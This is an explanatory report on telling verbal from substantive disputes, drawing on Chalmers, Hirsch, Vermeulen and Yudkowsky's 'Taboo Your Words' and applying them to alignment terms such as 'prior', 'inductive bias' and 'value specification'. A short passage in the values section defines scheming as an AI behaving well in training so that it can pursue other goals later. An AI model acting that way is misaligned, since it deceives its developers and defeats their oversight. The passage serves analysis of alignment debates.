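# Verbal and substantive disagreement in AI alignment theory

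## What are verbal disputes, priors, inductive biases and value specification?

A verbal dispute is an apparent disagreement about a subject that arises wholly from a disagreement about what a word means. Philosophers have long suspected that many of their own disputes are verbal. Many disputes in AI alignment theory, the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend or value, may be verbal too. Researchers argue over whether training a network involves a "prior", or whether "value specification" is still a hard problem, and it is often unclear whether they disagree about the systems themselves or about what these terms mean.

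The stock example of a verbal dispute comes from the philosopher William James, in *What Pragmatism Means* (1907). A squirrel clings to a tree trunk while a man runs round the tree trying to see it. The squirrel moves just as fast, keeping the trunk between them. James's camping companions were evenly split on whether the man goes round the squirrel, and they wanted him to break the tie. He told them that it depends on what they meant by "going round". If it means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, the man does go round it. If it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it, he does not, because the squirrel keeps its belly towards him the whole time. The campers already agreed about how the man and the squirrel moved, so once James had separated the two meanings, they had nothing left to argue about.

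One or two of the campers called this a "shuffling evasion" and said they meant plain English "round". They may have had a point about English, since perhaps most speakers use the phrase in one of the two senses. But the campers would have learned nothing new about the squirrel from a survey of speakers.

### Kinds of dispute

The fullest modern treatment of verbal disputes is the philosopher David Chalmers's paper *Verbal Disputes*. On his account, which is one of several, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when the parties disagree about what some expression in it means, and the dispute arises only because of that disagreement. A substantive dispute remains even when the parties agree on the meaning of every word. Chalmers's example is a dispute over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer. Two people can mean the same thing by "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife.

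Many real disputes are partly verbal, meaning that they arise partly from a difference over a word and partly from a difference over the facts or over what matters. Suppose that one camper uses "going round" in the compass sense and another uses it in the front-and-back sense, and that they also disagree about whether the squirrel kept pace. Separating the senses resolves part of their dispute, but they still disagree about how fast the squirrel moved.

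A verbal dispute can still be worth having. Whether an act counts as "murder" or "torture" may be, at one level, a question about a word, but a criminal sentence or a policy may depend on the answer. The label "merely verbal" is best kept for verbal disputes in which nothing the parties care about depends on how they use the word. The squirrel dispute fits this description, as would most arguments about whether a whale is a fish, if both sides accept that whales have lungs and warm blood and look a good deal like fish. If the parties were arguing over a contract that mentions fish, the dispute would no longer be merely verbal.

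The same confusion can also make people seem to agree, which Chalmers calls verbal agreement. Two campers might both say "the man goes round the squirrel", one using the compass sense and the other using the front-and-back sense while wrongly believing that the squirrel sat still. They accept the same sentence but hold different views of what happened, and because nobody is arguing, nobody is likely to notice.

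These labels describe a dispute between particular people, not the sentence they disagree about. Chalmers points out that "the man goes round the squirrel" could be the subject of a substantive dispute between people who agree that he went round an animal but disagree about whether it was a squirrel or a mouse. The campers' dispute is verbal because they agree on the background facts. So it is usually unhelpful to ask whether a debate is verbal without specifying who is having it. Two researchers may be talking past each other when they argue over a sentence, while two of their colleagues disagree about the same sentence because they dispute a fact.

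### Priors and Bayes' rule

Several contested words in alignment theory, including "prior", come from probability and machine learning. In the strict sense, a prior is the probability distribution over hypotheses that someone holds before seeing the data. Bayes' rule gives the distribution they should hold afterwards, called the posterior.

Take two urns. In urn A, 80% of the balls are red; in urn B, 20% are. Someone picks an urn out of sight, draws one ball from it, and the ball is red. How likely is it that the urn was A? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the form of the rule that answers this:

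P(A | red) = P(A) × P(red | A) / [P(A) × P(red | A) + P(B) × P(red | B)]

The vertical bar means "given". With an even prior, P(A) = 0.5, the result is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8. With a prior of 0.1 on urn A, it is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes updating as striking out every possibility that the evidence rules out, then scaling up the probabilities of the rest so that they add to one. An even prior is like having one urn of each type, with ten balls in each. Striking out the balls that are not red leaves ten, eight of them from urn A. A prior of 0.1 for type A is like having one urn of type A and nine of type B. That leaves 26 red balls, only eight of them from urn A.

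Suppose Ruth starts with the even prior and Omar with a prior of 0.1 for urn A. After the red ball, Ruth says "it was probably urn A" and Omar denies it. They mean the same by "urn", "red" and "probably", and they agree on how strongly each urn would predict a red ball, so their dispute is substantive and comes entirely from their priors. More evidence can settle it, but defining terms cannot. If whoever drew the ball puts it back and draws red again from the same urn, Ruth's probability for A rises to about 0.94 and Omar's to about 0.64, and both now say that it was probably A.

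The word "prior" can itself cause verbal disputes. In the comments under Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Inductive Bias*, a reader reported that a theme of several conference papers was that people are slow to update their priors. Yudkowsky replied that priors don't update, which is why they are called priors. He meant a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, which fixes in advance how its holder will respond to any evidence. In this sense, evidence changes the posterior but not the prior. The reader accepted the correction and restated the finding as one about slow-moving posteriors. The claim about people stayed the same, so this part of the exchange was verbal, and they resolved it within a couple of comments.

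### Inductive bias, weights and functions

Data alone never dictate what to expect next. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a small example. A learner sees that a function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and has to guess where it takes 0. The obvious candidate is the straight line f(x) = x, which gives 0. But the curve

g(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

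passes through the same three points, because the added product is zero at each of them. At 0 it gives −352. (Ebtekar and colleagues use arithmetic that wraps round at 19, as a clock wraps round at 12, and there the answer is 9.) In their version, where inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, about 288 quintillion functions fit the three observations, and exactly equal numbers of them give each possible value at 0. A learner whose prior treats all functions as equally likely will therefore have no opinion about 0 after seeing the data, just as it had none before.

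A learning method that does better than this needs some preference that the data did not supply. Its inductive bias is whatever makes it choose one generalisation over others that fit the data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defined it as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. "Bias" is not a criticism here. Yudkowsky wrote his essay partly for readers who had confused inductive bias with the bias that statisticians try to remove.

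Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, shows one way to build in such a preference. The learner can use polynomials of very high order, which can fit almost any data, but its error score includes a penalty that grows steeper for higher powers of x. If the data fall on a straight line, countless wiggly curves also fit them perfectly, but the learner picks the line because it has the smallest penalty. The penalty makes the wiggly curves less preferred without ruling them out. Whether every inductive bias amounts to a prior is contested.

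Most modern AI systems are neural networks, which are large formulas containing adjustable numbers called weights. A parameter setting assigns a value to every weight. Training usually uses gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a slight change in each weight would alter the network's error on the training data, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

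A network's parameter setting is distinct from the function it computes, which is the mapping from inputs to outputs, because different settings can compute the same function. Consider a toy network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The settings (2, 3), (3, 2), (1, 6) and (6, 1) all compute the same function, "multiply by 6". If each weight can be any whole number from 1 to 6, there are 36 settings but only 18 functions. Someone who treats all settings as equally likely gives "multiply by 6" a probability of 4 in 36, and "multiply by 25", which only (5, 5) produces, a probability of 1 in 36. Someone who instead treats all functions as equally likely gives each a probability of 1 in 18.

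Wilson makes the general point that a prior over parameters induces a prior over functions, and that, from a Bayesian perspective, the prior over functions controls how a model generalises. In the toy case, both people could sincerely say that they treat all models alike, so they would agree verbally while making different predictions.

### Values and scheming

The remaining terms concern what an AI system is supposed to do. Value learning means inferring what people want from what they do or say, so that nobody has to write it all down beforehand. This is difficult because, according to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), human behaviour gives only incomplete evidence of the intentions or values behind it. A person who skips the gym may dislike exercise, or may have meant to go and overslept.

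Value specification is, roughly, the task of conveying to an AI system what people value, but the phrase is used in different ways. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* separates three specification problems: deciding what the system ought to be aligned with, finding out what people actually want and what actions will lead to, and coping with a target that changes over time. *The Specification Trap* (2025) uses the phrase more narrowly, to mean capturing values in a fixed formal object, such as a numerical reward or a list of written principles, and then optimising the system towards it. If one researcher says value specification has become easier, meaning that systems are now better at working out what people want, and another says it is as hard as ever, meaning the choice of target, they are not necessarily contradicting each other. They might also disagree about the systems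 themselves, but we can't tell from their use of the phrase alone.

People are likely to agree verbally about "alignment" itself, using the same word while meaning different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) notes that the problem is commonly described as making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values, but that nobody can judge whether a system is aligned without knowing for whom, to what degree and by what standard. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, finds that the questions of what human values are and whose values count remain under-examined. These findings suggest that few people have checked whether they mean the same thing by "alignment". They don't prove hidden disagreement, since people who never define a word may still mean the same thing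 by it.

An AI system is scheming if it behaves well in training in order to pursue other goals later. As in the puzzle of the two curves, a system that shares its developers' goals and a scheming system could behave identically on every training example and differ only afterwards. Which of them training is likely to produce therefore depends on more than fit to the training data, which is why arguments about scheming so quickly become arguments about priors and inductive biases.

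### Why the distinction matters to researchers

Chalmers describes mere verbal disputes as "impediments to understanding". For example, two groups who use "prior" differently can spend months rebutting claims that neither holds. Experiments will not help, because both groups already expect the same results.

The opposite mistake, calling a substantive dispute verbal, is probably worse, and it is tempting because the diagnosis takes so little effort. Chalmers remarks that almost every philosophical dispute has been called verbal at some point. If someone had told Ruth and Omar that they merely meant different things by "probably", both would have been satisfied, but one of them would still have been relying on a poor prior. If two researchers expect different systems to come out of the same training run, at least one of them is wrong about something that may affect whether the system is safe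 to use. Calling their dispute verbal gives everyone a reason to stop looking for the error.

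## What makes a dispute verbal?

Philosophers have given several accounts of what makes a dispute verbal, most of them to handle a case that an earlier account got wrong. Many of these philosophers call any dispute that comes from a difference over words "merely verbal", even when something important depends on the word. This report uses "verbal" instead.

### Definitions and propositions

On the simplest account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal if each side takes it to be equivalent by definition to a different sentence, and both sides agree about whether each of those two sentences is true. James's campers fit this account well. His two senses of "going round" give the two defining sentences, and the campers agree that the man goes round the squirrel in the compass sense but not in the front-and-back sense.

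Chalmers points out that the equivalence has to come from definitions, or substantive disputes would count as verbal too. Someone who thinks that O. J. Simpson is a murderer must think that "Simpson is a murderer" has the same truth value as "snow is white". Someone who thinks he is innocent must think that it has the same truth value as "snow is green". They agree about the color of snow, so their dispute about Simpson would count as verbal if matching truth values were enough.

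A dispute that meets the definitional condition is normally verbal, but many verbal disputes don't meet it because the parties have no definitions to offer. Chalmers uses an example from *Moby Dick*, whose narrator, Ishmael, insists against the naturalist Linnaeus that the whale is a fish. Ishmael accepts the biological facts, and may be using "fish" for animals that look and live like typical fish, while Linnaeus uses it for a biological kind. But both may be unable to say exactly what a fish is, so there may be no pair of defining sentences for them to agree about.

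Another common account uses propositions instead of definitions. A proposition is what a sentence states on a particular occasion. On this account, a dispute is verbal if the disputed sentence expresses a different proposition for each party, and both parties accept the proposition that the first asserts and reject the one that the second denies. The case of Ishmael and Linnaeus is no longer a problem, since people can express different propositions without being able to define their words.

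This account fails when people defer to others about what their words mean. Chalmers imagines that both campers use "go round" in whatever sense their linguistic community gives it, and that the community has only one sense for it, say the compass sense. The two campers are then asserting and denying the same proposition, and the one who denies it is wrong, so on the propositional account their dispute isn't verbal. Yet they still agree about every movement of the man and the squirrel, and the argument would end as soon as someone explained the phrase.

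Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, quotes a more realistic example from the philosopher Brendan Balcerak Jackson. Fozzy, an American, says that more than seven billion people live on earth. Guido, a German who speaks good English, says that there are far fewer, because he assumes that "billion" translates the German "Billion", which means a million million. Guido intends the word to have its ordinary English meaning, so he asserts that there are fewer than 7 × 10⁹ people, which contradicts Fozzy. But he only meant to reject the figure 7 × 10¹², which Fozzy would also reject.

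Chalmers calls a dispute narrowly verbal if it fits the propositional account, and broadly verbal if it belongs to the wider class that includes deferential cases. The wider class is more useful for technical disputes because most people learn a word like "prior" from teachers and papers and intend to use it correctly, which puts them in much the same position as Guido.

### Hirsch and charity

The philosopher Eli Hirsch deals with deference by imagining two communities, one where everybody uses language as the first party does and another where everybody uses it as the second party does. The dispute is verbal if the parties, interpreting both languages correctly, would agree that each of them speaks the truth in their own community's language. If everybody in a community spoke as Guido does, "billion" would mean a million million there, and Guido's sentence would be true.

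To decide which interpretation is correct, Hirsch relies on a principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make people's statements true or at least reasonable. Dahlberg (2016), in *Diagnosing Verbal Disputes*, describes two parts of this principle. If someone regularly says "elephant" when elephants are present, we shouldn't interpret the word as meaning "apple" and suppose they keep mistaking elephants for apples. But if someone sees a pig-shaped rocket, says "that is a flying pig", and takes it back after a closer look, we should interpret the original statement as false.

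Hirsch argues that many disputes in ontology, the study of what exists, are verbal. For example, some philosophers say that there are tables, and others say that there are only particles arranged in the shape of tables. Hirsch holds that each side speaks truly in its own language. Dahlberg replies that such disputes often rest on further disagreements, such as what it takes to explain how an object changes over time, and that there is good reason to think those disagreements aren't about words. If that is right, two parties may seem to differ only in their choice of language when they also disagree about the reasons for that choice.

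Chalmers gives two cases that count against Hirsch's account. In one, two people agree that Sue said something false that she believed. The first assumes that any false statement is a lie and says that Sue lied, while the second says that she didn't. On reflection, the first speaker would admit that a lie requires more than a false statement. A community whose members talked and reflected as this speaker does would admit it too, so "Sue lied" would be false in their language, as it is in English. Hirsch's account therefore implies that the dispute isn't verbal, even though the two people agree about everything Sue said and believed.

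The other case concerns the word "tall". Some philosophers hold that there is an exact height at which a person becomes tall, although nobody can discover it. Suppose two of them know a woman's height to the millimetre and still dispute whether she is tall. The word may have the same meaning for both, and moving each to a community of like-minded speakers would not change that meaning. Again, they seem to disagree only about where the word applies.

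Requiring the parties' statements to be true raises a further problem. In *Words Matter* (Vermeulen 2013), a German called Muriel tells her American friend Hanna that John has bought a "beamer". She means a video projector, which is what the word means in German. Hanna takes her to mean a BMW and says that he certainly hasn't. Vermeulen observes that John may have bought neither. Muriel's statement would then be false even in her own language, and the dispute would still be verbal.

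A defender of Hirsch could answer that the parties only have to agree that the statements are true. But Hanna may never have wondered whether John owns a projector. When Muriel explains, Hanna might just say she didn't know that. She had no objection to Muriel's claim, but she hadn't agreed with it either.

Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, reads Hirsch more sympathetically, as describing a special class of verbal disputes in which the parties' two languages are equally good and each can express whatever the other can. This reading plausibly fits what he says about tables, but the class it describes doesn't include ordinary misunderstandings like Hanna's.

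### Disagreement about meaning

On Chalmers's own account, a dispute is verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. This covers all these cases. Guido is wrong about the meaning of "billion", one of Sue's critics is wrong about "lie", and the two philosophers disagree about "tall". It also covers words whose meaning shifts with context. If one person says that the basketball player Michael Jordan is tall, meaning tall for an academic, and another denies it, meaning tall for a basketball player, they disagree about what "tall" means in that conversation.

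Chalmers uses "in virtue of" to mean that the disagreement about meaning explains the dispute, in a stronger sense than merely causing it. Suppose that an argument about a word turns two people into enemies, and they then contradict each other about the weather out of spite. Their dispute about the weather isn't verbal, even though a disagreement about meaning caused it.

Chalmers admits that an opponent could resist even this. The opponent might say that people can use "go round" perfectly well without having any beliefs about what it means, or that the campers disagree about the phrase because they disagree about whether this man went round this squirrel, rather than the reverse. Chalmers says he doesn't know whether the objection is correct. He offers a looser, counterfactual version instead: if the parties agreed about the meaning of the expression, they would, if reasonable, agree about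 the sentence. This version doesn't assume that speakers have beliefs about meaning.

The counterfactual version also has counterexamples. Settling what a word means might make one party cooperative enough to give way on a factual point as well. Two unreasonable people may also have a substantive dispute that would disappear if they became reasonable, whatever they thought about the word. Both disputes would wrongly count as verbal.

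The philosopher Timothy Williamson gives a harder case. Some logicians reject the principle that, for any statement, either it or its negation is true, arguably because they disagree with other logicians about what "not" means. If both sides accept that "not" could have either meaning and differ only about how people actually use it, the dispute is plausibly verbal. But if one side holds that no word could have the meaning the other gives "not," Chalmers suggests that the dispute may be about logic, or about which meanings are possible.

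Because of such difficulties, he uses his formula to point to a familiar phenomenon rather than as a strict definition. He recognises the phenomenon partly by the pointlessness of the dispute. Pointlessness alone doesn't make a dispute verbal, since two people could argue about whether the first 10¹⁰⁰ digits of pi contain an odd or an even number of odd digits. The answer doesn't matter, but the question has one, and it doesn't depend on what anybody means by "odd".

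Critics have mostly attacked the assumption that speakers have beliefs about meaning. Cohnitz cites evidence that children become competent with language before they can make judgements about it. Vermeulen asks which beliefs these could be. If they include beliefs about which particular things a word applies to, too many disputes count as verbal. Two sailors who know what whales are but disagree about whether a shape on the horizon is a whale would count as disagreeing about the word. If they are beliefs about what whales are biologically, most people who use the word competently don't have them. These objections damage the definition, but they damage the counterfactual version less.

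### What speakers intend to convey

Other accounts start from what people are doing in conversation. Balcerak Jackson, quoted in Koch's *Merely verbal agreement, speaker-meaning, and defective context* (2025), describes a merely verbal dispute as a defective conversation in which the parties endorse contradictory sentences but do not give conflicting answers to any question that both accept as the one under discussion. For example, Fozzy is addressing whether there are more than seven thousand million people, while Guido is addressing whether there are more than seven million million.

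Koch suggests, plausibly, that we can tell whether people are addressing different questions by checking whether someone who accepts one answer could coherently accept either the other answer or its negation. This test has trouble with a case of verbal agreement. Two colleagues planning a project both say "let's meet bi-weekly", one meaning twice a week and the other every other week. They have misunderstood each other, yet both are apparently answering the question of how often to meet, and nobody could coherently want both schedules. We could divide that question into two narrower ones, one about each schedule, but to do so we would already have to know what each colleague meant.

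*Merely Verbal Disputes* (Jenkins, 2013) instead defines a verbal dispute in terms of its subject matter. A dispute is merely verbal when the parties are sincerely engaged in what looks like a dispute, do not disagree over its subject matter, and only appear to because they use some piece of language differently. *Merely verbal disputes and common ground* (Miller, 2022) quotes this definition.

Miller objects that the definition gives no way to identify the subject matter. A group in a pub is discussing American election results. Aidan says that Bernie Sanders won the election with 79.6% of the vote, and Evan says that it was 69.8%. Aidan is talking about the Alaskan primary and Evan about the Hawaiian one, and both figures are correct. The dispute looks merely verbal only because we have been told that they had different primaries in mind. Miller would replace subject matter with common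 ground, meaning what the speakers accept for the purposes of the conversation and take each other to accept. Both results were common ground in the pub. This helps with Aidan and Evan's dispute but not with Hanna's, since John's projector was never common ground between her and Muriel.

Vermeulen's account in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* handles Hanna better. It uses the philosopher Paul Grice's notion of speaker's meaning, roughly what a person intends to convey by saying something. The parties again use the same sentence with different speaker's meanings. Their dispute is wholly verbal when what one party means by the sentence is compatible with what the other means by denying it, and neither has a belief that conflicts with what the other means. The full definition, as Miller quotes it, adds that each party thinks the other is denying what they themselves meant.

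The condition about conflicting beliefs separates wholly verbal from partly verbal disputes. Peter says that most students see their supervisors biweekly, meaning every other week. Paul denies it, thinking that Peter means twice a week. The dispute was wholly verbal if Paul accepts the claim once he understands it, but only partly verbal if he says that even every other week is an exaggeration.

This account doesn't require anyone's statement to be true, or anyone to have beliefs about the meanings of words. Its weakness is that we have to find out what people intend, which Vermeulen admits can be difficult. For example, each of the two philosophers arguing over "tall" may insist on meaning "tall" in the ordinary sense, wherever the boundary falls. What they intend to convey then seems to conflict, although they agree about the woman's height. Knoll, who also relies on speaker's meaning,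 counts people as using an indeterminate word differently even when they intend its regular meaning. But she concedes that it is notoriously hard to tell using a word differently from having slightly different beliefs about the matter under discussion.

### Verbal disputes over substantive questions

Balcerak Jackson argues that a dispute can be verbal even when there is something to find out. Fozzy and Guido's dispute is verbal because of a defect in their conversation. The size of the world's population is still a perfectly good question, and so are the two narrower questions they were addressing.

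Knoll develops the point with the philosopher Ted Sider's account of insubstantial questions. On this account, a question is insubstantial when its answer depends on a choice between equally good meanings. For example, the pope is a bachelor if "bachelor" means an unmarried man, but not if it means an unmarried man who is eligible to marry. Both meanings fit the way people use the word, and neither marks a deeper division in nature than the other. "Was Kant a bachelor?" is substantive because the answer is yes on either meaning.

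Knoll shows that a question can be insubstantial without the dispute over it being verbal, and vice versa. Ada says that the pope is a bachelor and Bertie denies it. If they agree about his situation but use the word differently, they are having a verbal dispute over an insubstantial question. If instead both mean an unmarried man, and Bertie believes that the pope has a wife, their disagreement is real, although the question is as insubstantial as before. Conversely, a dispute over one billion can be verbal even though number words leave hardly any room for rival meanings.

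Whether a dispute is verbal depends on what particular people mean on a particular occasion, while whether a question is insubstantial depends on which meanings its words could equally well have. Each is still weak evidence of the other. If a word has two equally good meanings, two people are somewhat more likely to be using it differently. If experts have used a word differently for years, it may well have two good meanings.

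"Equally good" also needs a standard. Knoll notes that one meaning might fit ordinary usage better than another even though both are equally useful for research. A question could then be substantive by one standard and insubstantial by the other. Someone who calls a question insubstantial should therefore say what the rival meanings are and what they are equally good for.

### Does the network have a prior?

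Suppose Mira and Joel are looking at an untrained neural network, and both know how its weights were randomly set. Mira says the network has a prior, and Joel says it doesn't. Mira means that the random draw makes some functions more probable than others before any data arrive, as in the toy network where "multiply by 6" came up more often than "multiply by 25". Joel means that the network contains no list of hypotheses with a probability attached to each. Each agrees that what the other means is true.

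On every account, this dispute is verbal. Mira and Joel can define their terms, they express different propositions, and each speaks truly in the language of an imagined community of like-minded people. Their dispute comes entirely from a disagreement about the meaning of "prior". They are also addressing different questions and intend to convey compatible things. Both questions are still substantive, since someone could measure how often the random draw produces each function and examine the network for stored probabilities.

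Now suppose both say they are using "prior" as statisticians do, and statisticians give it a single meaning. The dispute is then no longer verbal on the propositional account, because Mira and Joel are asserting and denying the same thing. Hirsch, Chalmers and Vermeulen can still call it verbal, as long as the two still understand the word differently. The propositional account gives the less useful verdict here. Mira and Joel could find out from a textbook who was using the word correctly, but they would learn nothing new about the network.

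The accounts also differ if Joel has no idea how the program chose the weights. On Vermeulen's account the dispute is still verbal, because he doesn't reject what Mira means. On the propositional account it isn't, because he would have to accept what she means, and he can't yet do that. Chalmers's main formula plausibly counts the dispute as verbal, but his counterfactual version doesn't clearly do so, because Joel would have no opinion about Mira's sentence if he adopted her meaning. This difference matters less in practice, because the remedy on any account is for Mira to explain how the program drew the weights.

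The accounts differ more importantly if Mira and Joel also disagree about training. Mira expects the trained network to keep favouring the functions that were probable at the start, while Joel expects training to remove that preference, but neither has said so. Their dispute over the sentence "the network has a prior" is still verbal for Vermeulen, since each accepts what the other means by it. It is also verbal for Chalmers if settling the meaning of "prior" would settle the dispute. For Jenkins, it depends on what they have been discussing. They don't disagree about the untrained network, but they do disagree about how the network will behave after training, so if that is their subject, the dispute isn't merely verbal.

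Someone deciding whether to use the trained network needs to know about that disagreement, so it would be misleading to tell them only that Mira and Joel were having a verbal dispute. It would be more useful to say that the two differ over the word "prior", agree about the untrained network, and make different predictions about the trained one.

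## How can a dispute be tested, and when does the test fail?

Mira and Joel could each say what they meant by "prior", so it was easy to see where they differed. People often can't do this, and it may take a survey to find out what their community means by a word. Chalmers therefore proposes a test that doesn't need definitions, which he calls the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and see whether they can still find something to disagree about.

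### The method of elimination

The test starts with a sentence that one party accepts and the other rejects, and a word in that sentence that may be causing the dispute. Four steps follow.

1. Ban the word, along with any synonyms and close relatives that both parties recognise as such. Nobody may use the word or talk about it.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about.
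3. Check that settling this new sentence would help to settle the original dispute, and not merely by settling how to use the banned word.
4. If a word in the new sentence is also suspect, ban that word too and repeat.

If the parties find such a sentence, their dispute isn't wholly verbal, or at least a closely related dispute is substantive. If they search properly and find none, the dispute is probably verbal, with some exceptions discussed later in this section.

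People arguing over whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can stop using the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he used the knife. Answering that question would mostly settle the original one.

A dispute about Pluto shows why the third step is needed. Two astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, its orbit and everything else they can describe without the word "planet". They might still disagree about whether scientists should respect tradition. Or they might agree that the president of the astronomical society decides what "planet" means, but disagree about who the president is. Both of these disagreements are substantive, and settling either could end the argument about Pluto, but only by settling how to use the word "planet".

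The third step is the hardest to state exactly. In Chalmers's strict version, the disagreement about the new sentence has to explain the disagreement about the old one. His looser version is easier to apply. It requires that if the parties came to agree that the new sentence is true, they would, if reasonable, agree that the old one is true, and likewise if they came to agree that the new sentence is false.

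The looser version sometimes gives the wrong result. Suppose Jo says a restaurant is big, meaning that it has more than 50 seats, and Mo denies it, meaning that it doesn't have more than 100. Both think it has about 70, so their dispute is verbal. They also disagree about whether a coach party ate there last night. Jo thinks one did, but if she learned otherwise, she would put the restaurant at under 50 seats. Mo thinks none did, but if he learned otherwise, he would put it at over 100. Settling the coach party question either way would make them agree about whether the restaurant is "big", so the looser version wrongly counts that question as part of their dispute. Chalmers describes cases with this structure and thinks they are uncommon and do little harm, because the parties at least end up discussing something they really disagree about.

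The third step can also lead people to overlook a disagreement. Mira and Joel's disagreement about training fails this step because the result of training wouldn't change either's mind about whether the untrained network has a prior. It makes sense to write down every disagreement that appears, including those outside the original dispute.

Chalmers offers the method as a heuristic. It lets people use clear cases to judge unclear ones. It can't define a verbal dispute, because the second step is to look for a disagreement that isn't itself verbal, and whoever applies the test has to be able to recognise one.

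### Free will with subscripts

Questions of the form "What is X?" are especially likely to produce verbal disputes. For these, Chalmers recommends a special case of the method, which he calls the subscript gambit. If one party says X is one thing and the other says it is something else, they ban the term "X" and introduce "X₁" and "X₂" for the two answers. They then ask whether they disagree about anything involving X₁ or X₂.

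His main example is free will. Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Compatibilists say people could have free will even if determinism is true, and incompatibilists deny this. Suppose the compatibilist thinks of freedom as the ability to do what one wants, and the incompatibilist thinks of it as the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. Suppose they then ban "free", "freedom" and "free will", and call the first ability freedom₁ and the second freedom₂. They may well agree straight away that determinism leaves room for freedom₁ and rules out freedom₂.

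Whether the compatibilist and the incompatibilist still have anything to argue about depends on who they are. In one pair, the compatibilist says that a thief who did what he wanted is morally responsible for the theft, so freedom₁ is enough for moral responsibility. The incompatibilist says that nobody is morally responsible for anything without freedom₂. They have stated a disagreement without the banned words, and settling it would settle at least part of the original dispute. If they suspect "morally responsible" is ambiguous too, they can ban it as well, and they may still disagree about whether the thief deserves to suffer for what he did. Chalmers suggests that the philosophers P. F. Strawson and Galen Strawson differ in roughly this way.

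In another pair, both parties think that freedom₁ supports a limited kind of moral responsibility, perhaps enough to justify blaming the thief and making him return the money. Both think that only freedom₂ could justify punishing him as retribution. They also agree that freedom₂ would be very valuable and that freedom₁ is somewhat valuable. They disagree only about whether "free will" requires the stronger kind of responsibility, so their dispute is verbal. Chalmers gives J. J. C. Smart and Derk Pereboom as a possible example.

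Both pairs were arguing over the same sentence, "free will is compatible with determinism". A third pair might agree about moral responsibility but disagree about whether people can ever do otherwise than they do. Chalmers thinks this disagreement is more central to the dispute for the philosophers John Fischer and Peter van Inwagen. So failing to find a disagreement about responsibility doesn't show that a dispute over free will is verbal. The parties should look for disagreements on other questions before concluding that it is.

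The same exercise can help when nobody is disagreeing. A compatibilist who restates their view without using "free will" will probably make it clearer to an audience. Likewise, someone who claims an AI system is "aligned" could be asked to say, without using that word, what the system does and for whom.

### "Taboo Your Words" and precization

Many discussions of AI alignment take place on websites where a different version of this test was already familiar. Yudkowsky's essay *Taboo Your Words* (2008) names it after a party game in which players describe something without using the obvious words. In the essay, Albert and Barry argue about whether a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound. Once they give up the word "sound", Albert says that the tree generates acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it doesn't generate auditory experiences, so their claims don't conflict. If someone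 disputes "acoustic vibrations", Albert can say "pressure waves in a material medium", and if someone disputes "wave", he can write down the wave equation.

Chalmers published his paper three years after this essay, but he didn't get the idea from it. He had already applied the method to definitions of physicalism in a 2005 conference talk.

The two versions allow different replacements for the disputed word. Yudkowsky warns readers against inventing a new word for it and tells them to describe outward observables and interior mechanisms instead. Subscripting introduces new words, each with a definition. This difference doesn't matter in most disputes, because the parties can always write out the definitions in full.

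The difference between the two versions of the test may matter for Barry's half of the argument. When the phrase "auditory experience" is disputed, the essay on Read the Sequences replaces it with a description of a form of sensory processing in the human brain. Some philosophers, including Chalmers, think two people could agree about all the processing in a brain and still disagree about whether its owner experiences anything. They would say this replacement drops the question Barry was asking. The two versions give the same result for the falling tree, but they could therefore give opposite results for a dispute about whether mice are conscious.

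The philosopher Arne Naess proposed a gentler method, which he called precization. The parties keep the disputed word and make it more precise, possibly in several incompatible ways, so that "knowledge" becomes knowledge₁, knowledge₂ and so on. This resembles subscripting, except that the original word stays in use, which is convenient if people have to keep using it, for example because it appears in a law. But they can easily slip back into arguing about which precise version deserves the name.

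### "But which one is really X?"

People who have separated X₁ from X₂ often feel they still have something to argue about. They may agree about every property of both but insist that they disagree about which one is really X.

Chalmers discusses this reaction using the example of physicalism, roughly the view that everything depends on the physical. Some philosophers take this to mean that everything depends on the properties that a completed physics would mention, whatever those are (physicalism₁). Others add that none of those properties can be mental (physicalism₂). If a completed physics had to include consciousness among its basic properties, physicalism₁ could be true, but physicalism₂ would be false. Two philosophers who agree about all of this might still argue about which view is really physicalism.

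They might still disagree about which version of physicalism best fits the way other philosophers use the word, which is a question for linguistics or sociology. They might disagree about which version best fits the concept people use in ordinary thinking, which psychologists could study. Or they might disagree about which version serves a certain purpose, such as capturing what worries people about ghosts and souls. They can state that last disagreement without the word "physicalism", so it should have come up when they banned the word. Chalmers thinks that once the parties have settled these questions, nothing important is left.

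The philosophers Jonathan Schaffer and Timothy Williamson objected to Chalmers that whether the man goes round the squirrel appears to be a question about a man and a squirrel. If "going round" has a definite meaning in English, the question has a true answer, and believing it is surely better than believing a false one. Chalmers replies that anyone who knows exactly how the man and the squirrel moved, and lacks only this answer, lacks knowledge about language. He calls it "fetishistic" to value the extra true belief for its own sake, though he admits he can't prove that this attitude is mistaken.

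His better argument concerns cases where something does depend on the answer. Suppose someone offers a prize that pays out only if the man goes round the squirrel. The campers now have a reason to care, but they can still find out who wins by looking into how people use "going round". A dispute about the exact location of a particular particle is normally just as pointless, but the path of an asteroid heading for the earth might depend on it. Research into how people use the word "location" would not tell anyone where the asteroid will land.

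Chalmers advises asking which things can play the roles that people want X to play. This question can lead to real discoveries. For example, mathematicians needed the concept of a limit to define continuous functions and derivatives, and they made substantive progress by working out what sort of mathematical property could serve that purpose.
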